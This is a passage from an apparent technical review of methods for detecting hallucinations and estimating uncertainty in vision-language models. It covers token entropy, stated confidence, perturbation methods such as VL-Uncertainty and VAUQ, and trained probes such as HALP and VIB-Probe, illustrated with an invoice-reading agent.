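Based on these results, Seifi and colleagues proposed a rule that uses the maximum token entropy at T = 1 for answers of at most five words and the self-check for longer ones. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the rule had an AUROC of 0.74, the same as kernel language entropy. They then added a third pass with the abstention prompt and flagged every answer for which the model now returned "unknown", which raised the AUROC to 0.79.

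The third pass did not noticeably increase the share of questions the models could answer at a 20% error rate. This coverage was 0.48 with or without the pass, compared with 0.46 for kernel language entropy. Most of the errors that the abstentions caught were probably ones the rule had already ranked as doubtful. Seifi and colleagues designed the rule using results from the same benchmarks they tested it on, so a new set of questions would be a fairer test.

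The best coverage of any single score at a 20% error rate was 0.51 on short answers, 0.65 on sentences and 0.36 on long answers, well below the maximum that the models' accuracy allows. The short-answer figure averages very different benchmarks. The models answered 85% of ScienceQA questions correctly on average, so many of them could answer every question and stay within the 20% error rate without a warning score. On MMMU, where accuracy averaged 46%, no score achieved coverage above 0.20.

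A more accurate model often raises coverage more than a better score does. Average coverage ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 across the twelve models, and from 0.17 to 0.46 across the scores. AUROC, by contrast, varied more between scores (0.59 to 0.74) than between models (0.67 to 0.75). A developer who wants to process more invoices automatically should probably look for a model that reads them more accurately before trying to improve the score.

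### How well the stated numbers match accuracy

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues studied the confidence that models state on harder image and video questions. They asked ten models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, to reason in writing, then give an answer and their confidence in it. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, expected calibration error ranged from 0.05 for o3 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Most of the models were heavily overconfident.

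If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. GPT-4.1 was right 65% of the time with a calibration error of 0.32, which implies an average stated confidence of about 97%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right 39% of the time with an error of 0.50, which implies about 88%. Its accuracy was 26 points lower than GPT-4.1's, but its estimated confidence was only about 9 points lower.

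Xuan and colleagues also gave the models the same problems as images and as text. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the calibration error was 0.43 with images and 0.20 with text. In mathematics, o1's error was 0.19 with images and below 0.01 with text. The models solved fewer problems from images, but their confidence did not fall to match. The exception was o3, whose error over all the problems was 0.04 with images and 0.08 with text. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use images in their reasoning, and Xuan and colleagues credit this for their better calibration. But they note that both models are closed and come from one company, so it is hard to tell which part of the training was responsible.

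Xuan and colleagues prompted models to describe the image and state their confidence in the description, then solve the problem using that description. This lowered the error of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 0.43 to 0.37 and of InternVL3 78B from 0.41 to 0.33. For o4-mini, simply asking for its confidence as a second step worked slightly better.

Xuan and colleagues measured calibration, not ranking, so their results do not show whether stated confidence can pick out the wrong answers. The low calibration error for o3 is compatible with both good and poor ranking.

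Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared the probability of the chosen option's token with the probabilities a model stated for each option when asked, using the same multiple-choice image questions. The two often diverged, with a model stating high confidence in an option whose token had a low probability. Dang and colleagues combined both numbers and the gap between them in a logistic regression fitted to labeled answers, which gave lower calibration error than either number alone. They then shifted all the combined scores so that average confidence matched accuracy, without changing the scores' order.

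### Scores that still work on closed models

Dang and colleagues could include GPT-4o because OpenAI's interface returned its token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google returned token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never returned them for Claude. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew them for its reasoning models. None of the 13 scores in that study that use probabilities, hidden states or attention could run on the three closed frontier models it tested.

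This rules out token entropy and the self-check as defined above, along with the length-based rule. A developer could ask the true-or-false question several times and count the answers, but that requires more queries and gives a coarser score. The remaining signals are mainly stated confidence, abstention and the comparison of repeated answers.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared methods for estimating a model's confidence on image questions from MMMU-Pro, using four models. The paper's own method, which estimates confidence from past experience, did best, scoring 0.78 to 0.83. It requires one answer and one short further call. Agreement among ten samples scored 0.76 to 0.77, and stated confidence came close to the paper's method on only one of the four models.

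Stated confidence has done better on text than with images. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. On three sets of open questions, a single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72, well above the 0.60 that Seifi and colleagues found with images. The average rose to 0.77 when the model listed several candidate answers and divided 100% among them and "none of the above". Asking for that list five times and averaging the results gave 0.83, compared with 0.76 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for kernel language entropy, also with five samples.

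The advantage was larger for GPT-5-mini. Asking once for a list of candidate answers gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 on each question set, while semantic entropy gave 0.69 to 0.75 and needed five answers. One of the sets is weak evidence because GPT-5-mini got about 95% of its 500 questions right, leaving only about 25 errors to detect. Still, the result suggests that asking for rival answers is worth trying with images too. For example, an agent could ask for the two or three most plausible readings of a blurred total, with a probability for each.

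No experiment explains why stated confidence did so much better in Wang and Zhang's tests than in those of Seifi and colleagues. The two studies used different models and questions, and Wang and Zhang had the models reason before stating a confidence. Wang and Zhang's average AUROC fell to 0.70 when they inferred confidence from phrases such as "I am not very sure" instead of a number.

Other tests of closed models measure calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) gave 15 frontier models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some about things nobody could know, and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a random guesser that states its true chance of being right. With four options, such a guesser would state 25% and score 0.19, while a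 model that is right 70% of the time but always claims to be certain would score 0.30.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when the models filled gaps in written proofs. When the models stated the highest level of confidence, however, the error was 0.12 for Gemini, 0.05 for Claude and below 0.01 for GPT-5.2. A system that acts only on the most confident answers could have relied on GPT-5.2's confidence in that test, but much less on Gemini's.

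A separate model can also judge the answers of a closed one. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes an estimator trained on responses from several popular models, including closed ones. The estimator reached an AUROC of 0.86 on responses held back from training. Its developers found that adding image questions to the training data helped with text. The estimator is fast, but like any trained model, it may do worse on kinds of questions its training data did not cover.

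### From a benchmark to a working cut-off

A self-check can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a fixed cut-off. On ScienceQA, the self-check had a good AUROC of 0.77, but in Seifi and colleagues' fixed cut-off test it correctly flagged or passed only 64% of answers. Since 85% of the answers were right, never raising a warning would have been more accurate. At least a fifth of all answers must have been correct but flagged.

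The ranking of the scores also changed between benchmarks. On MMMU, where most answers were wrong, the self-check's cut-off worked best, with 67% of decisions correct. Semantic entropy reached at most 51%, below the 54% that flagging every answer would have achieved. A developer who had tested only on ScienceQA would have rejected the self-check, even though it worked best on MMMU.

A score can also do well for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty. In VLM-UQBench, Wang and colleagues used photographs and questions from blind people to measure how well scores distinguished poor images from clear ones. This tests whether a score detects a difficult input rather than a wrong answer. On the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67, but answer length alone had 0.78. The model refused to answer for 46% of the poor images and 2% of the clear ones, and a refusal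 that explains what is wrong with the photograph is probably longer than a one-word answer. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for length, even the best score based on repeated answers fell to 0.51, about chance. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best score still had 0.73 after the same correction, so the problem varies between models.

Mixing easy and hard questions in one test can have a similar effect. Suppose a model correctly reads 95 of the 100 printed invoices in a test and 50 of the 100 crumpled receipts. A score that only detects crumpled paper would have an AUROC of 0.78, higher than any in the table of Seifi and colleagues' results. At a company that receives only printed invoices, that score would be the same for every document, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

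## Experiments that alter the image or make the question unanswerable

Suppose a model reads the total on a photographed invoice as $1,240.00. If the reading comes from the image, a slight blur should not change it, but covering the total should make the model much less certain. If the model instead relies on word associations learned from text, as when it answers "orange" for a picture of a blue orange, its answer and confidence may stay the same after either change.

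Some uncertainty scores measure how much a model's answers vary after harmless changes to the input. High variation can show that the model was unsure. Other scores measure whether the model's confidence falls when the evidence is removed. If it doesn't fall, the answer may never have depended on the image.

### Blurring the image and rewording the question

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, make harmless changes to the image and the question together. Their method has five steps:

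1. The model answers the original question at a temperature of 0.1. This is the answer to be judged.
2. Software makes five copies of the image, each blurrier than the last.
3. A small text model rewords the question five times, at rising temperatures, so that the later versions stray further from the original wording.
4. The model answers the five altered pairs, with the mildest blur matched to the mildest rewording.
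5. The software computes the semantic entropy of the five answers. A result above 1 counts as a warning.

With natural logarithms, five answers that split three, one and one have an entropy of 0.95, while a split of two, two and one gives 1.05. The method therefore raises a warning only if no meaning has a majority. When a question has just two options and every answer picks one of them, the entropy cannot exceed 0.69, so the method never raises a warning. The entropy also leaves out the original answer. If the model first read $7,240.00 and then read $1,240.00 from all five altered copies, the score would be zero and the wrong payment would go through. An agent could catch that case by comparing the readings from the altered copies with the original one.

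Zhang and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on four benchmarks and counted how often the method correctly labeled an answer as hallucinated or not. It beat semantic entropy in all 40 comparisons. On the 218 questions of MM-Vet, the gain ranged from 1 to 11 percentage points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain repeated sampling labeled 72.5% of the answers correctly. Blurring alone raised that to 77.1%, rewording alone to 74.3%, and both together to 82.1%.

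The gain depends heavily on the settings. With the same model and questions, a wider range of blur lowered the result from 82.1% to 76.1%, and a narrower range lowered it to 74.3%. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter rewording model with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered it to 73.4%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to unnecessary details that the larger model added. The settings behind the 82.1% were the best in each comparison, but these comparisons used the same questions as the final result, so the method would probably do less well on new questions.

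Rotating the image (70.2%), cropping it (67.4%) and erasing a random square (64.7%) all made detection worse than with plain sampling. These changes can alter the right answer, so a different answer no longer indicates doubt. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the question. A blur that leaves a dog recognizable can make a 1 on an invoice look like a 7.

### Video, sound and three-dimensional scans

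*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which three of the same researchers worked on, describes a version for other kinds of input. For video, the software drops frames or trims the clip, and can also alter the picture in each frame. For sound, it changes the volume or pitch or shifts the recording in time. For point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space, it removes some points at random or moves them slightly. If the model's output is an image or a recording, a second model first describes it in words. The software then computes semantic entropy as before.

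The table gives the AUROC of three scores, averaged over three benchmarks for each kind of input.

| Input | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | *Uncertainty-o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Video | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Sound | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Point clouds | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The alterations helped most with sound, where plain sampling was not much better than chance. But each kind of input had its own model and benchmarks, so the differences between rows may have little to do with the kind of input. Some of the individual results behind the averages were also weak. The method had an AUROC of 0.52 on one video benchmark and 0.56 on MM-Vet with the closed model GPT-4o, where semantic entropy had 0.53.

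### Contrasting a readable image with a distorted one

Harmless changes are especially hard to find in medicine, where a blur can erase a hairline fracture. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, designed a method called VASE to address this problem. It alters the scan only weakly, samples several answers and groups them by meaning. It then repeats the sampling and grouping with a distorted scan, which shows how often the model gives each answer when it has little usable evidence. VASE raises each group's share of the answers if the group is more common with the weakly altered scan, and lowers it if the group is more common with the distorted one. The score is the entropy of the adjusted shares.

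Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" 60% of the time and "normal" 40% of the time when shown a readable chest X-ray, but "pneumonia" only 20% of the time and "normal" 80% of the time when the image is distorted. The difference suggests the evidence for pneumonia comes from the image, so VASE gives "pneumonia" more weight, and the entropy falls.

On two sets of open medical questions, VASE detected hallucinations better than earlier methods. However, it can miss answers that may not depend on the scan. If the model answers "normal" every time for both the readable and the distorted scan, the score is zero, as it is with semantic entropy.

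*VIHD* (2026), a later medical method, finds the model's decoder layers that rely most on visual information, changes that information there while the model generates its answers, and computes semantic entropy from the result. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods on three medical datasets and two models.

### Comparisons with plain sampling

Altering the input takes extra work and does not reliably improve on asking the same question several times. Seifi and colleagues tested each alteration separately on part of their data. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.67 with repeated, unaltered questions, 0.67 with blurred images, 0.66 with reworded questions and 0.67 with both alterations. With both, the share of questions the models could answer at a 20% error rate fell from 0.19 to 0.14.

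The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement with the *VL-Uncertainty* results. Zhang and colleagues used the same threshold of 1 with and without alterations. Altered inputs tend to produce more varied answers and therefore more warnings. On a benchmark where most answers are wrong, more warnings mean more correct labels, even if the score ranks the answers no better. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so this does not affect it.

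VASE did somewhat better. In the full comparison by Seifi and colleagues, it matched semantic entropy with five samples instead of ten, which by their count cuts the passes through the model from eleven to six.

The benefit also varies between models. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared VL-Uncertainty with semantic entropy on four models and four benchmarks. VL-Uncertainty had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 16 cases. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its AUROC was higher on all four benchmarks, by 0.06 to 0.19, partly because semantic entropy was close to chance on three of them. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was lower on two of the four, by 0.08 and 0.10. A developer who already collects repeated answers should therefore test whether altering the image adds anything for the model in use.

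### Covering the evidence

All the scores described so far depend on disagreement between answers. Park and colleagues' method, VAUQ, can also flag an answer that never changes. It measures how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer it has already written.

The method first computes H, the average token entropy of the answer. It then looks for the parts of the image that mattered most, using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token of the answer draws on each image token. It adds up these weights over the middle and later layers of the decoder and removes the image tokens with the highest totals. In one setup with LLaVA-1.5-7B, it removed 60% of them. Finally, it runs the same answer through the model again without those tokens and recomputes the entropy. The image-information score, IS, is the increase:

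IS = H(evidence covered) − H(full image)

VAUQ = H(full image) − α × IS

The constant α sets how much the image-information score counts, and a higher VAUQ means that an error is more likely.

With α = 1, VAUQ can assign different risks to two answers that both have a token entropy of 0.2 with the full image. The first answer is a reading of an invoice total. Covering the total raises the entropy to 1.0, so IS is 0.8 and VAUQ is −0.6. The second is "orange" for the blue orange. Covering the fruit leaves the entropy at 0.2, so IS is 0 and VAUQ is 0.2, which indicates a higher risk.

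Park and colleagues tested this on ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with one image that fits common knowledge and others that contradict it. The table gives the AUROC on each kind of image for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Score | LLaVA, expected image | LLaVA, contradictory image | Qwen, expected image | Qwen, contradictory image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
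| Image-information score | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| VAUQ | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

When the image contradicted common knowledge, token entropy was slightly worse than guessing, because the models tended to be at least as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The image-information score did much better on those images but was weak on ordinary ones. Combining the two was slightly worse than using the image-information score alone on the contradictory images, but matched token entropy on ordinary ones. The combination is therefore a sensible choice when the type of image isn't known in advance.

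VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, although some of its leads were as small as 0.001. It is also fast because the model does not have to generate additional answers. On ViLP, LLaVA took 0.73 seconds per question with VAUQ, 7.05 with semantic entropy and 13.6 with VL-Uncertainty.

The choice of what to cover matters moderately. The VisualCoT benchmark marks the region of each image that contains the evidence. With LLaVA, covering the marked region gave an AUROC of 0.79, covering the region identified from attention weights gave 0.78, blanking the whole image gave 0.75, and covering random parts gave 0.73. A developer without access to attention weights could therefore get most of the benefit from a blank image, but would still need token probabilities.

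VAUQ requires no training, but someone has to choose α and the share of the image to cover. The best values differ between datasets, though values chosen on one dataset seem to work fairly well on another. Values chosen on MM-Vet gave an AUROC of 0.72 on the benchmark CVBench, compared with 0.73 for values chosen on CVBench itself.

A more serious limitation for the invoice agent is that VAUQ measures whether an answer depends on the image, not whether the model read the image correctly. If the model confidently misreads a 1 as a 7, covering the digit will still raise the model's uncertainty, so VAUQ will lower its risk estimate. The same happens when the model copies the subtotal instead of the total. VAUQ is best at finding answers that the model could have given without the image.

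### Questions that the image cannot answer

A model should say so when it lacks the evidence to answer a question. *Certainly Uncertain*, a 2024 benchmark by Khyathi Raghavi Chandu and colleagues, contains 178,000 image questions in pairs, one answerable and one not. The researchers made some pairs by editing a photograph so that a question about it could no longer be answered. For others, they had a language model write both kinds of question from a caption. The benchmark's taxonomy divides epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty into finer types.

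The pairs prevent a model from scoring well by always answering or always declining. Chandu and colleagues also proposed confidence-weighted accuracy, which accounts for the model's confidence as well as whether it was right, so a confident mistake counts differently from a hesitant one.

OpenAI ran a simpler test when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and asked the questions anyway. Its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Yet o3 was the best calibrated of the ten models that Xuan and colleagues tested on ordinary image questions. Good calibration on such questions evidently does not guarantee that a model will notice a missing image. An agent could face the same situation if an image upload fails without an error message, but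 a few lines of code can check for this before the agent queries the model.

### Stated confidence on damaged photographs

In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) damaged images with noise, blur and heavy compression at five levels of severity, and asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence. In one example, GPT-4 Vision identified the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added some noise, it said, again with 95% confidence, that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

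On 36 easy questions, the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy at every level of image damage. On 29 deliberately hard questions, accuracy fell faster than confidence as the damage became more severe, so calibration error rose for every model and every kind of damage. The question sets are small because the researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. The models are now several generations old.

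The models sometimes refused to answer when the damage was severe. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of both accuracy and calibration, so a model could improve both figures by declining the images it would have misread. On the easy questions, GPT-4 Vision refused blurred images more often than the other two models and was also better calibrated. This link did not hold for noise, where the three models refused at similar rates but differed in calibration.

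*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on damaged photographs. It tested two models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 pictures of food, each with four possible names for the dish. The pictures were damaged in six ways, including low light, glare and motion blur, at three strengths each. SmolVLM rarely gave a usable confidence number, while Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition.

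The average probability of Qwen's answer tokens is probably a better signal of whether its answer is right than its stated confidence, though the advantage is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Pictures with strong glare are a better test than undamaged ones because they caused 13 errors. On those pictures, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for stated confidence, with overlapping margins of error. On undamaged pictures the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.49, but Qwen got 99 of the 100 right, so both figures depend on how a single wrong answer ranked.

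Both signals failed when the pictures were very dark. At 15% of the original brightness with added noise, Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average token probability by 0.06. Among the dark pictures, token probability predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.62, and the margin of error included chance (0.5). SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its token probability was no better at predicting errors.

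The multiple-choice format may have made this worse, since it gave the models no way to decline. In a separate run, Ferdous rescaled the confidence using a correction fitted on undamaged pictures. This lowered the calibration error under most conditions but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in the dark. Ferdous recommends checking the image before it reaches the model. An invoice agent could measure the brightness and sharpness of each photograph and ask for a new one if either is too low, without relying on the model's confidence.

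## Detectors trained on a model's internal states

A model's hidden states hold much more information than its output. Some of that information may distinguish correct readings from incorrect ones even when stated confidence and token probabilities do not. Probes learn from labeled examples how to find it.

To build a probe for the invoice agent, a developer would follow five steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand photographed invoices and save its answers.
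2. Compare each answer with the true total and label it right or wrong.
3. Save the model's hidden state for each invoice, at a chosen layer and position.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state.
5. Test the classifier on invoices kept out of the training data.

The simplest classifier is linear:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, training sets 4,097 values. Many probes add a few layers so they can use combinations of those numbers. Training the probe does not change the vision-language model, but that model usually has to be open-weight.

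A probe can read the hidden states after the model has processed the image and the question but before it generates the first output token. A warning at this point saves the most computation, because the agent can ask for a better photograph without generating an answer. However, like semantic entropy, such a probe scores the question rather than a particular answer. A probe that runs during generation can stop the model at a doubtful word. One that runs afterwards can use the whole answer, but it can't save the computation used to generate it.

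### HALP's warning before the first word

HALP probes read a model's internal states before it generates the first output token. To build them, Kogilathota and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4 label the answers. On a sample of 200, GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three people 97% of the time. They trained separate probes for each model on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average AUROC over the eight models for each of the three places the probes read. For the two places in the decoder, the table uses results from the final layer.

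| Where the probe reads | What it can draw on | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder, averaged over the patches | image | 0.69 |
| Decoder, last image token | image | 0.69 |
| Decoder, last question token | image and question | 0.87 |

The last image token contains no information about the question because the image comes first in the sequence and each position draws only on earlier ones. At the last question token, probes on seven of the models had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.94. The exception was FastVLM-7B, with 0.61, and no other token position or layer raised it above 0.71. The best layer was the final one for Gemma 3 but was halfway through the decoder for Molmo, so a developer would have to search for the right layer again with each new model.

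Running the probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to write a typical answer. At the cut-offs that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, the probes for the seven models caught between 57% and 80% of hallucinations, and 49% to 57% of their warnings were correct. Gemma 3 hallucinated on about 11% of the questions. In 1,000 such questions, its probe would flag about 136 answers, of which 78 would be hallucinations. The other 864 answers would contain about 32 hallucinations, an error rate of just under 4%. This is a large improvement on 11%, but still above the 2% threshold in the invoice example. It is also slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the test questions.

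### Recognizing errors or recognizing hard questions

HALP's training and test questions come from the same six benchmarks, which range from simple questions about objects to visual illusions, mathematics and questions designed to mislead. A probe could therefore do well by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, without detecting anything about how the model handled a particular image.

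Several of HALP's results suggest that this accounts for part of the score. The probe on the vision encoder had an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even though it never receives the question. Without the question, it could hardly have detected the model's confusion about it, so it probably learned which kinds of picture come with difficult questions. The probe on the last question token scored 0.86 for three models at the first decoder layer the researchers read, where the model has barely begun to combine the image with the question.

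The results for separate kinds of question support the same conclusion. Kogilathota and colleagues sorted the questions into eight domains, and the average AUROC within every domain was below the overall average of 0.87. That can happen when a score gains from telling the domains apart, like the score in the earlier example that detected only crumpled paper. A score based only on a question's domain would have an AUROC of about 0.64, given the error rates in the eight domains. Finer distinctions, such as spotting the misleading questions, could raise it further.

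Recognizing the domain cannot fully explain the probes' performance, since they averaged 0.86 within each of the two largest domains, object recognition and attributes. They were much weaker on questions about relations between objects, where they averaged 0.71, and on questions about video and the order of events, where they averaged 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The 0.46 is very uncertain because the test set included only about 34 of those questions. For reading text, the domain closest to invoices, the average was a promising 0.86, but this figure is also uncertain because each model made only about seven mistakes in about 100 test questions for its probe to detect.

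A classifier given only the question would show how well the wording alone predicts hallucination, but Kogilathota and colleagues did not test one. The closest comparison is in *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025), which trained a detector on questions from A-OKVQA, a benchmark that requires common sense as well as vision. Given only the text of the question and of LLaVA-13B's answer, the detector had an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the model's hidden states raised it to 0.81. The hidden states therefore add considerable information beyond the wording within a single benchmark, though the wording may reveal more in a mixture of six.

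### Tests on unfamiliar data

Testing a probe on a dataset it was not trained on is a stricter check, and ordinary probes often do badly on it. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) studied text models and found that detectors based on internal states did not carry over well even between similar question-answering datasets. One published method did no better than chance on the Dolly dataset when its settings came from RAGTruth. The paper suggests that the detectors relied on cues specific to a task or dataset.

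*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.94 when its probes were applied to the question-answering part of HaluEval, another text dataset. The probes can also check answers from closed models, because they use the hidden states of a second, open "observer" model that processes the finished answer. Each probe works only with the observer model, layer and numerical precision it was trained on, so replacing the observer requires retraining the probe.

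With images, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, trained probes on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, and then tested them on long descriptions in which people had marked the errors. The performance of an ordinary probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by 32.4%. Their own probe, which lost less, tries to discard whatever is irrelevant to hallucination. It reads the outputs of all the attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between positions, at the last token of an answer or sentence. It then compresses them into 256 numbers. Training minimizes

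loss = prediction error + β × (information kept about the input)

The second term penalizes the probe for keeping details that do not help it predict the label. A probe without this penalty can memorize peculiarities of the training data, such as the style of its questions.

The table compares VIB-Probe with the ordinary probe and with average token entropy. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four models, with training and test items from the same dataset.

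| Dataset | Token entropy | Ordinary probe | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, yes-or-no questions about objects | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, also attributes and relations | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| M-HalDetect, long descriptions | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| COCO, captions | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

VIB-Probe's advantage over the ordinary probe grew when the researchers rotated the test images, blurred them or changed their brightness. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.77, while VIB-Probe's fell from 0.97 to 0.89. For an agent that receives photographs from many phones, this robustness would matter more than a further gain of 0.01 or 0.02 on clean images.

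In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) build sensitivity to disturbance into the probe's training. They add more and more noise to the hidden states, or change the wording more and more, and penalize the probe if its confidence in an answer rises as the disturbance grows. They expect solid knowledge to survive small disturbances and hallucinations to come from unstable regions at the edge of what a model knows. On text questions, their probe beat an ordinary one in 15 of 16 comparisons, although about half of the gains were smaller than one percentage point.

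### Combining signals across the answer

Hidden states and token probabilities carry some of the same information, but a detector works better with both. In the HARMONY experiment with LLaVA-13B, the detector's AUROC was 0.80 with text and token probabilities, 0.81 with text and hidden states, and 0.84 with all three. HARMONY feeds these inputs, token by token, into a small transformer with 113 million parameters, which can learn which words in an answer matter. For example, if the model writes "The man is looking up", the uncertainty about "up" should count for more than the uncertainty about "is".

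Mushtaq and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate at or below 10%. LLaVA-13B's coverage was 65% on A-OKVQA but only 20% on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, even though HARMONY's AUROC was higher on VizWiz (0.89 against 0.84). Many VizWiz photographs are too poor for the question to be answerable, so there are fewer correct answers to accept. Invoices photographed in a hurry may be closer to VizWiz than to A-OKVQA.

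HARMONY needed about 2,000 labeled training answers to match a simple average of the token probabilities, which requires no training, and about 6,000 to beat earlier trained detectors. Its AUROC fell as the researchers replaced more of the A-OKVQA test questions with ones from OK-VQA, a similar benchmark. The AUROC of the token-probability average fell too, so some of the decline probably came from the new questions rather than the detector's training.

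Some detectors look only at the first output token, which can miss errors that appear later. If an answer begins "The total is $7,240.00", the first token is just "The". Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, therefore add up evidence over the first ten tokens. Their detector, MTRE, reads the scores that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary, not the hidden states beneath them. For each output token i, a small network estimates the probability p that the answer is truthful, and MTRE computes

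Λ = Σ_i ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

A negative total counts as a warning. Suppose the estimates for three tokens are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The terms are 0.41, 0 and −2.20, so the total is −1.79 and MTRE raises a warning. It would not have done so from the first token alone. The sum treats the tokens as independent evidence, but they are not independent, so it can count the same doubt several times when several tokens reflect it.

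The later tokens helped when models counted simple shapes. Averaged over four older models, the AUROC rose from 0.87 with the first token to 0.92 with ten for overlapping circles, and from 0.85 to 0.91 for triangles. The later tokens did not help on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, where the AUROC was 0.71 with both methods. On two benchmarks of unsafe or misleading questions, the first token was enough to identify which kind of question the model had received, and the later tokens added little.

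### Word position as a shortcut

In long captions, a detector can seem to find hallucinations when it is only tracking how much the model has written. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, perhaps because a model mentions the large, obvious objects first and then guesses what else the scene should contain. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a score based only on an object's position in the caption. Its AUROC averaged 0.80 across six models, compared with 0.81 for the best of five published scores based on hidden states or attention.

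None of these five scores involves training a probe, but some of them rely on the same shortcut. Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moved it toward the start of the caption, and separately replaced them with uninformative text, which left it roughly where it was. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in two scores based on attention. Those two scores also worked almost as well when the researchers kept the caption but replaced the image with a blank gray one. When they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, hallucinations moved toward the beginning and both scores performed near chance.

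A trained probe could learn this shortcut just as easily. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports that a conventionally trained detector of hallucinated objects averaged 52.7% accuracy on some groups of cases, little better than chance. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with word position and checking whether it responds when the image changes. They also found that signals complement each other. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that combined word position with all five internal scores, token entropy and negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone.

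### Asking about one object at a time

A model can also check its own caption one object at a time. Wang and Lai showed models only the image and asked about each object in the caption, for example "Is there a cup in this image?" The probability of "yes" separated hallucinated objects from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, without any training. The self-check for whole answers scored much lower in earlier tests, though on different data. Answering a question about one object is simpler than judging a paragraph. Leaving out the caption also helps slightly, perhaps because the model cannot rely on what it has already written.

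The models still answered "yes" for 38% to 56% of the objects they had hallucinated, and the probabilities of "yes" for these overlapped with those for real objects. The scale also differs between models, so rejecting the riskiest 35% of objects would require a cut-off of 0.75 for LLaVA and 0.9999 for Qwen.

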